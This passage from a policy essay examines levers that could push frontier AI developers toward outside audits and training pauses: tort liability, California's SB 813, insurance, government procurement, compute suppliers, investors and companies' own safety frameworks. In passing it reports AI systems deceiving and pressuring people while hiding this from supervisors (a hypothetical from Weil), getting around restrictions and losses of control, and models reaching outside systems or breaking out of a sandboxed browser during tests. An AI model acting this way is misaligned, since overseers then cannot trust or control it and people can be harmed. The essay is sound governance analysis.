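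Developers may also argue that the First Amendment protects their models as speech. This argument is weak against most of California's case, because breaking into a computer is not speech and the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, but it is stronger against an order not to build a model. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, though the case was still at an early stage. Orders to publish can also raise First Amendment problems. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. Requiring a confidential audit would be easier to defend than requiring developers to publish opinions about risk.

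Federal law would preempt state audit requirements only if Congress passed something like the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Bonta would then argue that California's ban on unfair competition is old and applies to every business. OpenAI could answer that a court order to hire an auditor has the effect the Act forbids, however old the underlying law is.

Even a strong case may be too slow. If California's suit moved at the pace of the Johnson & Johnson case, the trial court would give judgment in mid-2030 and the appeals would end in 2033. The models in the complaint would be obsolete by then, so a useful order would have to cover how OpenAI tests and monitors any model.

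A settlement could come much sooner. OpenAI has reason to settle before discovery, because internal messages disclosed in this case could help Florida and the nonprofits in theirs. The state would save time but might get weaker terms, since its lawyers would have to decide what an assessor should examine before their experts had seen the logs.

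## Liability, legal protection for audited developers, and insurance

An attorney general usually sues to stop a practice, but people and companies harmed by an AI model can sue for damages. A developer that expects to pay damages may buy an audit even where no law requires one. The audit's value to the developer depends on which liability rule the court applies.

### Negligence and strict liability

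Under negligence, the usual rule in American injury cases, victims must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. An audit is evidence of care because it shows that an outsider looked for dangers, and perhaps that the developer fixed them.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil explains that courts tend to ask a narrow question about care. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, not whether the developer should have trained the model at all. This makes audits useful in court, because an auditor can easily confirm that a company took standard precautions.

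Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil wants them to treat frontier AI the same way, but says negligence is the only basis for liability that current law clearly offers.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $400 million of harm, and an audit costs $5 million (all figures are invented). Under negligence, the developer would lose half of the resulting lawsuits without an audit and a fifth of them with one. The audit cuts the developer's expected damages from $10 million to $4 million, so the audit is worth buying even if it prevents no harm. Under strict liability, the developer's expected damages are $20 million, and an auditor's certificate does not reduce them. The audit then pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of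 harm to 3.75% or less.

Strict liability also gives a developer more reason to pause than negligence does. A company that has already run every standard test gains little in a negligence suit by holding a model back for another three months. Under strict liability, it avoids paying for any harm the extra work prevents.

### How an audit can help the plaintiff

An auditor's report may prove that a developer knew about a danger. If the developer released the model anyway, the report would be very strong evidence for a plaintiff. It might also support punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation when a defendant acted maliciously or recklessly. In the negligence example, an unfixed finding might raise the developer's chance of losing from 50% to 90%. Its expected damages would then be $18 million, compared with $10 million if it had never hired an auditor. A company that doubts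 it will fix what auditors find therefore has a reason not to hire them.

A company can sometimes keep such a report confidential by having its lawyers commission it to give legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. The company can then claim that the report is privileged, which means the other side can't demand it, but courts don't always agree. After hackers stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because it would have commissioned a similar one for ordinary business reasons. A routine annual audit would be even harder to protect.

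Keeping an audit privileged also makes it poor evidence of care, because the developer generally can't show a jury the flattering parts of the report and withhold the rest. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts either, so a plaintiff can still question the engineers about what happened.

Legislatures can provide stronger protection. Oregon created a privilege for companies' environmental audits in 1993, and other states followed. A similar privilege for AI audits would encourage developers to look for problems, but it could also deprive victims of evidence they need. A narrower rule might keep an auditor's recommendations out of court while leaving test results and incident records available. Federal courts already have a comparable rule that bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent.

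### Disasters that no company could pay for

The threat of damages works poorly when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and spending $50 million on an audit and repairs would halve that chance (invented figures again). The public would gain an expected $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than $20 billion, so it would save only an expected $20 million, less than the $50 million it would spend.

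Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it doesn't have the money to pay the damages a court awards against it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concludes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could survive a $20 billion judgment, but startups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic might manage by raising more money from investors. He chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover for a single company.

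Trout's figures date from 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it would probably survive a $20 billion judgment now. Ordinary damages are therefore a better deterrent than they were, but the higher valuation does not help with a disaster that costs several trillion dollars or, in the worst case, leaves no courts to sue in.

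### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a model causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and conceals this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, with damages of $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that would give each another $20 million.

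Current law is an obstacle to such awards. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove about an AI accident. The US Supreme Court also suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. Weil believes that state courts could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that legislatures could act faster.

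A jury would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury can make a better one than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer a licensing agency. But an error by a factor of ten, which seems quite possible, would turn a $2 billion award into $200 million or $20 billion. An auditor's report written before the accident would be one of the few pieces of evidence that neither side had produced for the trial.

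The proposal depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, the damages would do little about the most extreme risks. If the largest insurable loss is $20 billion, the limit is $20 trillion in the first case and $200 billion in the second. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that near misses happen, though few of them have left a victim with large losses to sue over.

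Developers might also learn to prevent near misses but not catastrophes, for example by training a model out of small, visible deceptions. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the award larger the more that preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. This makes sense in principle, but the jury would also have to estimate the size of that reduction.

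Some critics fear that strict liability would slow useful research. Weil answers that it discourages a project only when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. That holds if the developer captures most of the benefit, but a developer whose model speeds up medical research everywhere may not. Weil would use subsidies to compensate developers for the benefits they don't capture.

### How SB 813 lost its safe harbor

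A safe harbor protects a company from some liability if it meets a set condition, such as passing an audit. In 2025 California State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced SB 813, which would have created one for AI. The state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certificate would have given both the developer and the businesses that used the certified product a complete defense in lawsuits over injuries and property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

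SB 813's sponsor was Fathom, a group that hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The committee's staff described a hypothetical case in which a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill as then written, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the system's developer. Senator McNerney agreed to weaken this protection from lawsuits, and later versions of the bill removed it.

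| Version | What a certificate or audit would do in an injury suit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the victim could rebut with evidence |
| June 2026 | No defense or presumption |
| Signed September 9, 2026 | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case |

The May 2025 version of SB 813 protected only developers, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the following summer's version, which would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for safety well beyond it. On August 24, two weeks before the governor signed the bill, legislators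 removed the commission and both sets of standards.

The remaining provisions set up a system for approving auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and the procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, says that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California.

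### Why a developer might still take part

The law no longer contains a safe harbor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This protection is weak because courts could already consider whether a company followed safety standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, pointed out in 2025. The clause mainly makes it harder for a plaintiff to argue for keeping an audit from the jury.

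The clause could also hurt the developer. It covers the fact that an audit took place, whether or not the company did well, and nothing in the law makes the auditor's report confidential, so a plaintiff could use a critical report under the clause.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that the clause would pressure companies to get audits defensively. It asked legislators to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The signed text is narrower. It rules out liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, which seems to leave a plaintiff free to point out that a developer skipped an audit its rivals had passed. If that argument succeeds in court, it may persuade more developers to get audited than the protection does.

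The group also complained that the law does not specify who identifies a standard or how. Developers therefore can't yet know which audit would count. The legal benefit will remain mostly theoretical until the agency settles this, which may not happen before 2028.

The remaining incentives are commercial. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be reason enough to seek a certificate. Developers may also save money by using one audit to meet more than one requirement, since the law requires the agency to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere, where practicable. A developer already required to have an Illinois audit might need only a little more work to get a California one.

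### Virginia's study

Virginia considered a similar system, but without a safe harbor to protect developers in court. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have made the state's technology agency license IVOs. Each applicant would have had to define an acceptable level for every risk it wanted to verify. If a verified model then caused material harm of that kind, the IVO would have lost its license, unless the agency let it correct the problem.

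Virginia legislators turned the proposal into a bill for a study, which passed by 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026). The governor signed it in April. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to consider, among other things, whether anyone can measure AI risks well enough to verify them, and to report by November 1, 2026. The act's instructions to the commission don't mention liability. A legislative committee approved $25,000 for the work, which is a twelfth of the lowest estimate for a basic audit of one frontier developer.

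### Whether a safe harbor is a good idea

Supporters of a safe harbor want to reward companies for voluntary audits. A fine has to be very large to influence a frontier developer, but protection from lawsuits becomes more valuable as the possible damages grow. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that a certificate under the 2025 version of SB 813 could become "a strategic asset". A group of academics and civil society experts argued that independent certifiers could update their standards faster than a government agency.

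The Senate Judiciary Committee feared that developers would stop looking for new dangers once they had a certificate. In the negligence example, a complete defense saves the developer the whole $10 million of expected damages, so further safety work can't reduce its damages any more. Businesses that used a certified model would have a reason not to examine it, because they could lose their protection only if someone proved that they meant to cause harm. Certifiers competing for clients might also lower their standards, and the harshest penalty they faced under the bill was losing their designation.

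A more limited safe harbor would avoid some of these problems. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense in data breach suits if they follow a recognized cybersecurity framework. An AI version could cover only the risks that the auditor examined, expire when the developer changed the model, and be void if the developer withheld information. It could also protect the developer only from punitive damages, so that victims would still receive compensation. But the quality of the audit limits the value of any safe harbor, and developers would presumably choose and pay their auditors here too.

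### How an insurer can require an audit

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has its own reason to want an audit. But insurance can make a developer less careful, since someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. According to Trout, insurers try to reduce this risk by charging riskier customers more, leaving customers with part of each loss, monitoring them, refusing to insure them unless they follow certain practices, and rejecting claims when they have broken the terms.

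An insurer can use its prices, exclusions or conditions to encourage audits. It might charge $12 million a year for $200 million of cover, but only $6 million if the developer passes an audit (invented prices). A $5 million annual audit would then save the developer more than it cost. The insurer could also exclude harm from models that no outsider had tested, or make cover conditional on an annual audit and on repairs within 60 days of a serious finding. Rejecting a claim punishes a developer that can pay the damages itself, but if the developer can't pay, the victims go uncompensated.

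Pressure from insurers works best on companies that need insurance. A developer with annual revenue of $47 billion can pay $200 million itself, so a discount of a few million dollars won't persuade it to accept an audit. But according to Trout, business customers practically require AI developers to carry general liability and cyber policies. An insurer that threatens to cancel these policies therefore puts the developer's sales at risk.

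Insurers can be poor regulators. Trout, who works for an AI insurer and wants insurers to play a larger role, acknowledges that some have underpriced policies to win market share, rewarded box-checking, or encouraged customers to hide information. An insurer might well prefer a confidential audit to a public one, because a public report could lead to more claims.

### The market for AI insurance

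Most existing insurance policies were written before insurers thought much about AI and don't mention it. In 2025 brokers generally expected these policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favor, which gives insurers a reason to change it.

Trout reported in December 2025 that AI exclusions were becoming more common. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion by itself only removes cover, but it creates demand for audits if an insurer offers to restore the cover to companies that pass one.

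A few insurers sell products of this kind. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, publishes a safety standard for AI agents and links its insurance to an audit against that standard. Since 2018 the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems that it has first assessed itself. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers losses from malfunctioning AI tools and also requires an assessment first. These products mainly suit businesses that use AI for a particular job. An insurer can test how often a customer service agent gives wrong answers far more easily than it can test whether a frontier model might escape its developer's control.

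Frontier AI developers have little insurance compared with what they could owe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one source put the amount much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 1.5% of a $20 billion judgment. According to Trout, standard policies also almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which rules out cover for several of the disasters that AI safety laws are meant to prevent.

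### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A legislature could require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, as the United States did with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators buy insurance and capped their liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the cap equals the maximum insurance available to the industry. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, all operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, so each has a financial interest in its rivals' safety. Nuclear insurers also inspect the plants and can charge more when they find problems.

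*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar bargain for AI. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to insure against them. In his later paper, Trout adds that the insurer should ideally be a mutual, a company owned by the developers it insures. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, because no outsider's money would then be at risk and nobody would have a reason to insist on a strict audit.

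Weil rejects the cap. A $20 billion limit would give even the richest developer the same incentives as the $20 billion company in the earlier example, which declined an audit worth $1 billion to the public. He argues that a cap does not suit AI because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. He leaves open whether the cap was right for nuclear power. He would instead require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor persuade its investors to set aside enough money could not deploy the model.

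Weil's rule would pause a release until an insurer or the investors accepted the risk, without any official having to order the pause. An outside audit would be an obvious way to persuade them. Because the rule applies at deployment, it might not cover a model that a company uses only for internal research.

Compulsory insurance also needs a definition of what it covers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A release of radiation is fairly easy to recognize, but if a criminal uses a model to plan part of a cyberattack, the insurer and the developer could argue for years about whether the model caused the loss.

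Pricing is even harder. Car insurers can study millions of accidents, but no AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind these proposals cover. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of causing one every year, there would still be about a one in five chance that none of them did so in three years. $20 billion of cover should cost at least $1 billion a year if the annual risk is 5%, but only about $2 million if it is 0.01%. An insurer can't tell from a three-year record without catastrophes which price is right, and the record becomes less useful every few months as new models come out.

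Insurers faced a similar problem when nuclear power was new. Trout expects AI insurers to do what nuclear insurers did and model how an accident could happen step by step, instead of counting past losses. They would need internal data from developers, such as how often agents get around their restrictions and how quickly staff notice. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control is the kind of record they could use, and an insurer could refuse to quote a price until an auditor had checked it.

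## Conditions set by customers, suppliers and investors

A customer, a supplier of computing power or an investor can make an audit a condition of a deal without a new law, just as an insurer can. The contract might require the developer to pass an annual audit, or to stop a training run if an evaluator raises a defined alarm. If the developer breaks the term, the customer stops paying, the investor stops lending or the supplier switches off the chips.

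Here, the sanction S in the first section's decision rule is the value of the deal. The hypothetical audit had an expected cost of $25 million, so a customer worth $10 million a year in profit could not make the developer accept it, while the supplier of half its chips easily could. The threat works only if the developer can't quickly replace the other party and that party would rather lose the deal than drop the condition. So far, the parties with the most power have mostly used that power for other purposes.

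### What governments require when they buy AI

The US government already requires outside security checks of many AI services it buys. Under FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, an independent assessor normally examines a service before agencies use it to handle government data. The assessor looks at access controls, encryption and logging, but doesn't test whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

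In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test AI systems before using them for "high-impact" purposes, such as deciding who gets government benefits. It also said their contracts should let them keep monitoring a system after they buy it. Each test covers one use, so an agency could approve a model for processing claims and learn nothing about its ability to hack.

Public buyers in the EU can choose to use model contract clauses, updated in 2025, that let them audit an AI supplier. A British procurement note from the same year gives buyers optional questions to ask suppliers about their use of AI, which lead to disclosure rather than testing.

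The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many US agencies, proposed broader terms in March 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), they would have overridden a seller's own terms of service and let the government use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA dropped the license for any lawful use in June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes a revised draft that mainly protects government data in language models. The draft was still a proposal in July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compared it with the March version.

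A purchasing condition takes effect when a government agency signs or renews a contract. A developer that refuses the condition loses the sale at once, but one with enough private customers can do without the agency's business.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most forceful use of purchasing power in 2026 was to oppose a developer's own safety limits. In February, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic refused. On March 3, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

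Anthropic sued over both designations and has so far won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California struck down the first designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That designation was based on a law about adversaries who might compromise military systems. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The second was based on a procurement law that covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that the government did not have to show bad intent.

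According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the procurement law also required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

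An agency could use the same power to exclude a developer that refused outside testing. But the ruling may do more to discourage pauses than to encourage audits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the court focused on a supplier's potential to deny or limit functions the government needs. A developer that promises to withdraw a model when evaluators find a serious flaw keeps that ability, so a government lawyer could call the promise itself a supply chain risk. The reasoning could also apply to other developers, because the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

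The designation came within weeks of Anthropic's refusal, though the Pentagon gave itself until September 30 to end all its work with the company. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has verified. It still took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter and raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. Anthropic could afford to lose this customer, but a smaller company that depended on defense contracts would probably have given in.

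### What a supplier of computing power could demand

Frontier developers rent much of their computing power. A cloud contract could require an auditor's certificate before a customer starts a very large training run, and let the provider suspend the run if the certificate lapses. The provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and how much electricity and network traffic those chips use. These measurements would usually reveal a large training run, but not what the model is learning, especially if the customer encrypts its data. The provider would still need an auditor to judge whether the model was dangerous.

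Elon Musk claims to have set roughly this kind of condition. After his company SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent computing power to Anthropic, he wrote that SpaceX could take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) notes that this clause was not in the press release. Musk's wording also doesn't specify who would decide whether the AI had harmed humanity.

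SpaceX may not need such a clause. Either side can end its agreement with Anthropic with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). The companies have since expanded the deal, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Losing that capacity within three months would disrupt both Anthropic's training and its sales. But SpaceX also owns a rival AI developer, and Musk has said he wanted a short deal in case he needed the computing power back. A rival could easily use a safety clause to hold up a competitor, unless an independent auditor decided when the clause applied.

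Anthropic's other big suppliers are less able to add conditions now. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage". The Amazon agreement runs until April 2036. A supplier can't add an audit requirement to a signed contract unless the developer agrees, so its best chance to add one is when the developer asks for more capacity.

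Such contracts also make a training pause more expensive, because Anthropic pays for the chips whether or not it trains on them. It could use them to serve customers instead, but only if there were enough demand.

Cloud providers may not want to insist on audits. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. An audit that delayed a model could cost them money in all three roles. Microsoft, which took a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI in 2025, has a similar conflict of interest. Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so competitors would not want either company to read their audit reports. If either company imposed a condition on others, people would ask why it did not meet the same condition itself.

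A developer that lost a major supplier could not replace it quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic warns investors it competes for computing power with some of the world's largest companies. But Anthropic buys from at least six providers, so losing any one of them could slow its training without stopping it.

### Conditions on chip exports

The US government can set conditions on the chips themselves, and it already requires a license to export the most advanced ones to China and some other countries. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, if an independent laboratory in the United States tested the chips first. The laboratory tests what the hardware can do and does not examine the models later trained on it.

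A license could instead require the buyer to let outsiders evaluate any frontier model trained on the chips, but this is only an idea. A more modest formal proposal, made by the Commerce Department in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained certain powerful models, without requiring an audit.

Refusing an export license stops the next shipment but doesn't remove the chips a buyer already has. Foreign buyers would struggle to find an equally good substitute for Nvidia's chips, so they have a strong reason to accept a license's conditions. Those conditions don't apply to an American developer that trains its models in the United States, because a domestic sale needs no export license.

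### Investors and lenders

Lenders and investors can protect themselves with covenants, which are promises in a financing contract. If a developer broke a covenant to have an annual outside audit, a lender could demand early repayment and an investor could withhold its next installment.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, set a condition of this sort in 2025. It led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI that could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganized its business by the end of the year. OpenAI finished reorganizing in October. It already wanted to reorganize, so the condition was easier to accept than an intrusive audit would be, but the case shows that investors can make funding depend on meeting a deadline for a major change.

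Investors also ask for outside checks when their returns depend on the results. Under an October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The declaration would have changed Microsoft's rights to revenue and technology. Investors have a less direct stake in preventing a catastrophe that would mainly hurt other people.

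A loan covenant can take effect within days if a payment is due, but it gives a lender little influence over a developer with plenty of cash. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its listing. A lender that insisted on an unwelcome audit would probably lose the business to one that did not.

### Shareholder votes and stock market disclosures

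Shareholders of a listed company can put resolutions to a vote at its annual meeting, though most do not bind the board. One of Alphabet's 2026 resolutions, reproduced in PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*, was for a third-party assessment of how the company could limit false information. It won about 9% of the vote. Another, which won less than 4%, would have made the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. SHARE (2026), one of the investors behind that resolution, called such oversight a baseline requirement. According to Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results*, Meta's shareholders rejected all ten of that year's proposals, including one on oversight of AI data use that won about 10%.

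These totals understate outside investors' support, because the founders of both companies hold shares with extra votes. A 2024 resolution on AI misinformation failed at Meta despite winning 56.3% of the independent vote, by Open MIC's count in *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) similarly gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while shares held by its strategic partners mostly carry none. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board, so its trustees are better placed than ordinary shareholders to press for an audit.

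Microsoft has no founder with such control. In 2025, more than 26% of its shareholders' votes supported a proposal for a report on whether its safeguards keep customers from using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The proposal was on the ballot again for December 8, 2026. AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* lists four resolutions for that meeting, none of them for outside tests of frontier models.

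Shareholders get this chance only once a year, and may soon lose it at some companies. Since November 2025, SEC staff have largely stopped judging whether a company may leave a resolution off the ballot, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience And Takeaways For The 2027 Season* (2026). The SEC has also proposed rescinding the federal rule on such resolutions. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to propose resolutions through 2027, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

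A company must describe its important risks before it can sell shares to the public, so a stock market listing brings out information sooner. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* reports that Anthropic disclosed delaying the training of a new model by more than a month while it improved its security. Anthropic also described how four of its models had reached outside computer systems during tests, after a testing partner mistakenly left internet access on. Investors could learn this without demanding an audit, but the account was Anthropic's own.

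Disclosing risks does not necessarily make investors favor caution. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The filing devoted more than 90 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. OpenAI plans to postpone its own listing until 2027, so investors will have to wait for a similar document from it.

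### Certificates for business customers

Large companies often ask for certificates before they buy software, and AI developers supply them because a missing certificate can delay a sale. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such certificates cover different matters from a test for catastrophic risk.

| Check | What outsiders examine | What they can miss |
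|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Whether the company's controls protect customers' data | What the model can do |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the company has policies, responsible staff and regular reviews for managing AI risks | Whether a particular model is dangerous |
| Test for catastrophic risk | Whether the model can help make a weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or evade control | Whether customers' data is safe |

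The difference reflects what customers stand to lose. A bank is harmed directly if an AI company leaks its records, but it bears only a small part of the harm from an engineered disease. If it demanded a test of whether a model could help make biological weapons, it would be bargaining mostly for other people's benefit. Several large buyers could share the effort of bargaining by asking for the same evaluation report along with the usual certificates.

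Customers could act quickly. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company remains bound to its computing suppliers. Losing one customer would hardly matter to a developer of that size, though losing a large group would. But customers have been favoring new models. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that held back its next model for safety reasons could expect some of those customers to try a rival's.

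## Companies' own promises to pause, and what they did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026, although no court, regulator or customer made them. Each had published a safety framework that describes when it should hold a model back. But most of the pauses followed incidents in which a model had got into systems it was supposed to stay out of, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

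### How a pause clause works

A pause clause needs a threshold, a test of whether a model has crossed it, a safeguard the company must then have in place, a consequence if that safeguard is missing, and a rule about who can waive the requirement. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how these parts work together.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests of its Astra model. One used 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra turned far more of them into attacks than OpenAI's previous model did, and it also used two previously unknown flaws. In a test led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran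 commands on the underlying computer.

Before OpenAI releases a model at the lower threshold, High, its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs them during development too, so reaching that threshold can lead to a training pause. The framework's full text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs.

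The word "sufficiently" leaves much to OpenAI's judgment. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether the safeguards are good enough, with advice from an internal safety group, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI had warned in early August that Astra might be Critical. On September 1 it announced in a single post that the model had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were already adequate for release. That assessment may have been correct, but OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree with it.

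A pause clause also does nothing about a danger that the company's tests miss. After its models attacked outside systems in the summer, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company's automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

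### What the leading developers promise now

OpenAI's framework is the most explicit about training, but the company may change its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

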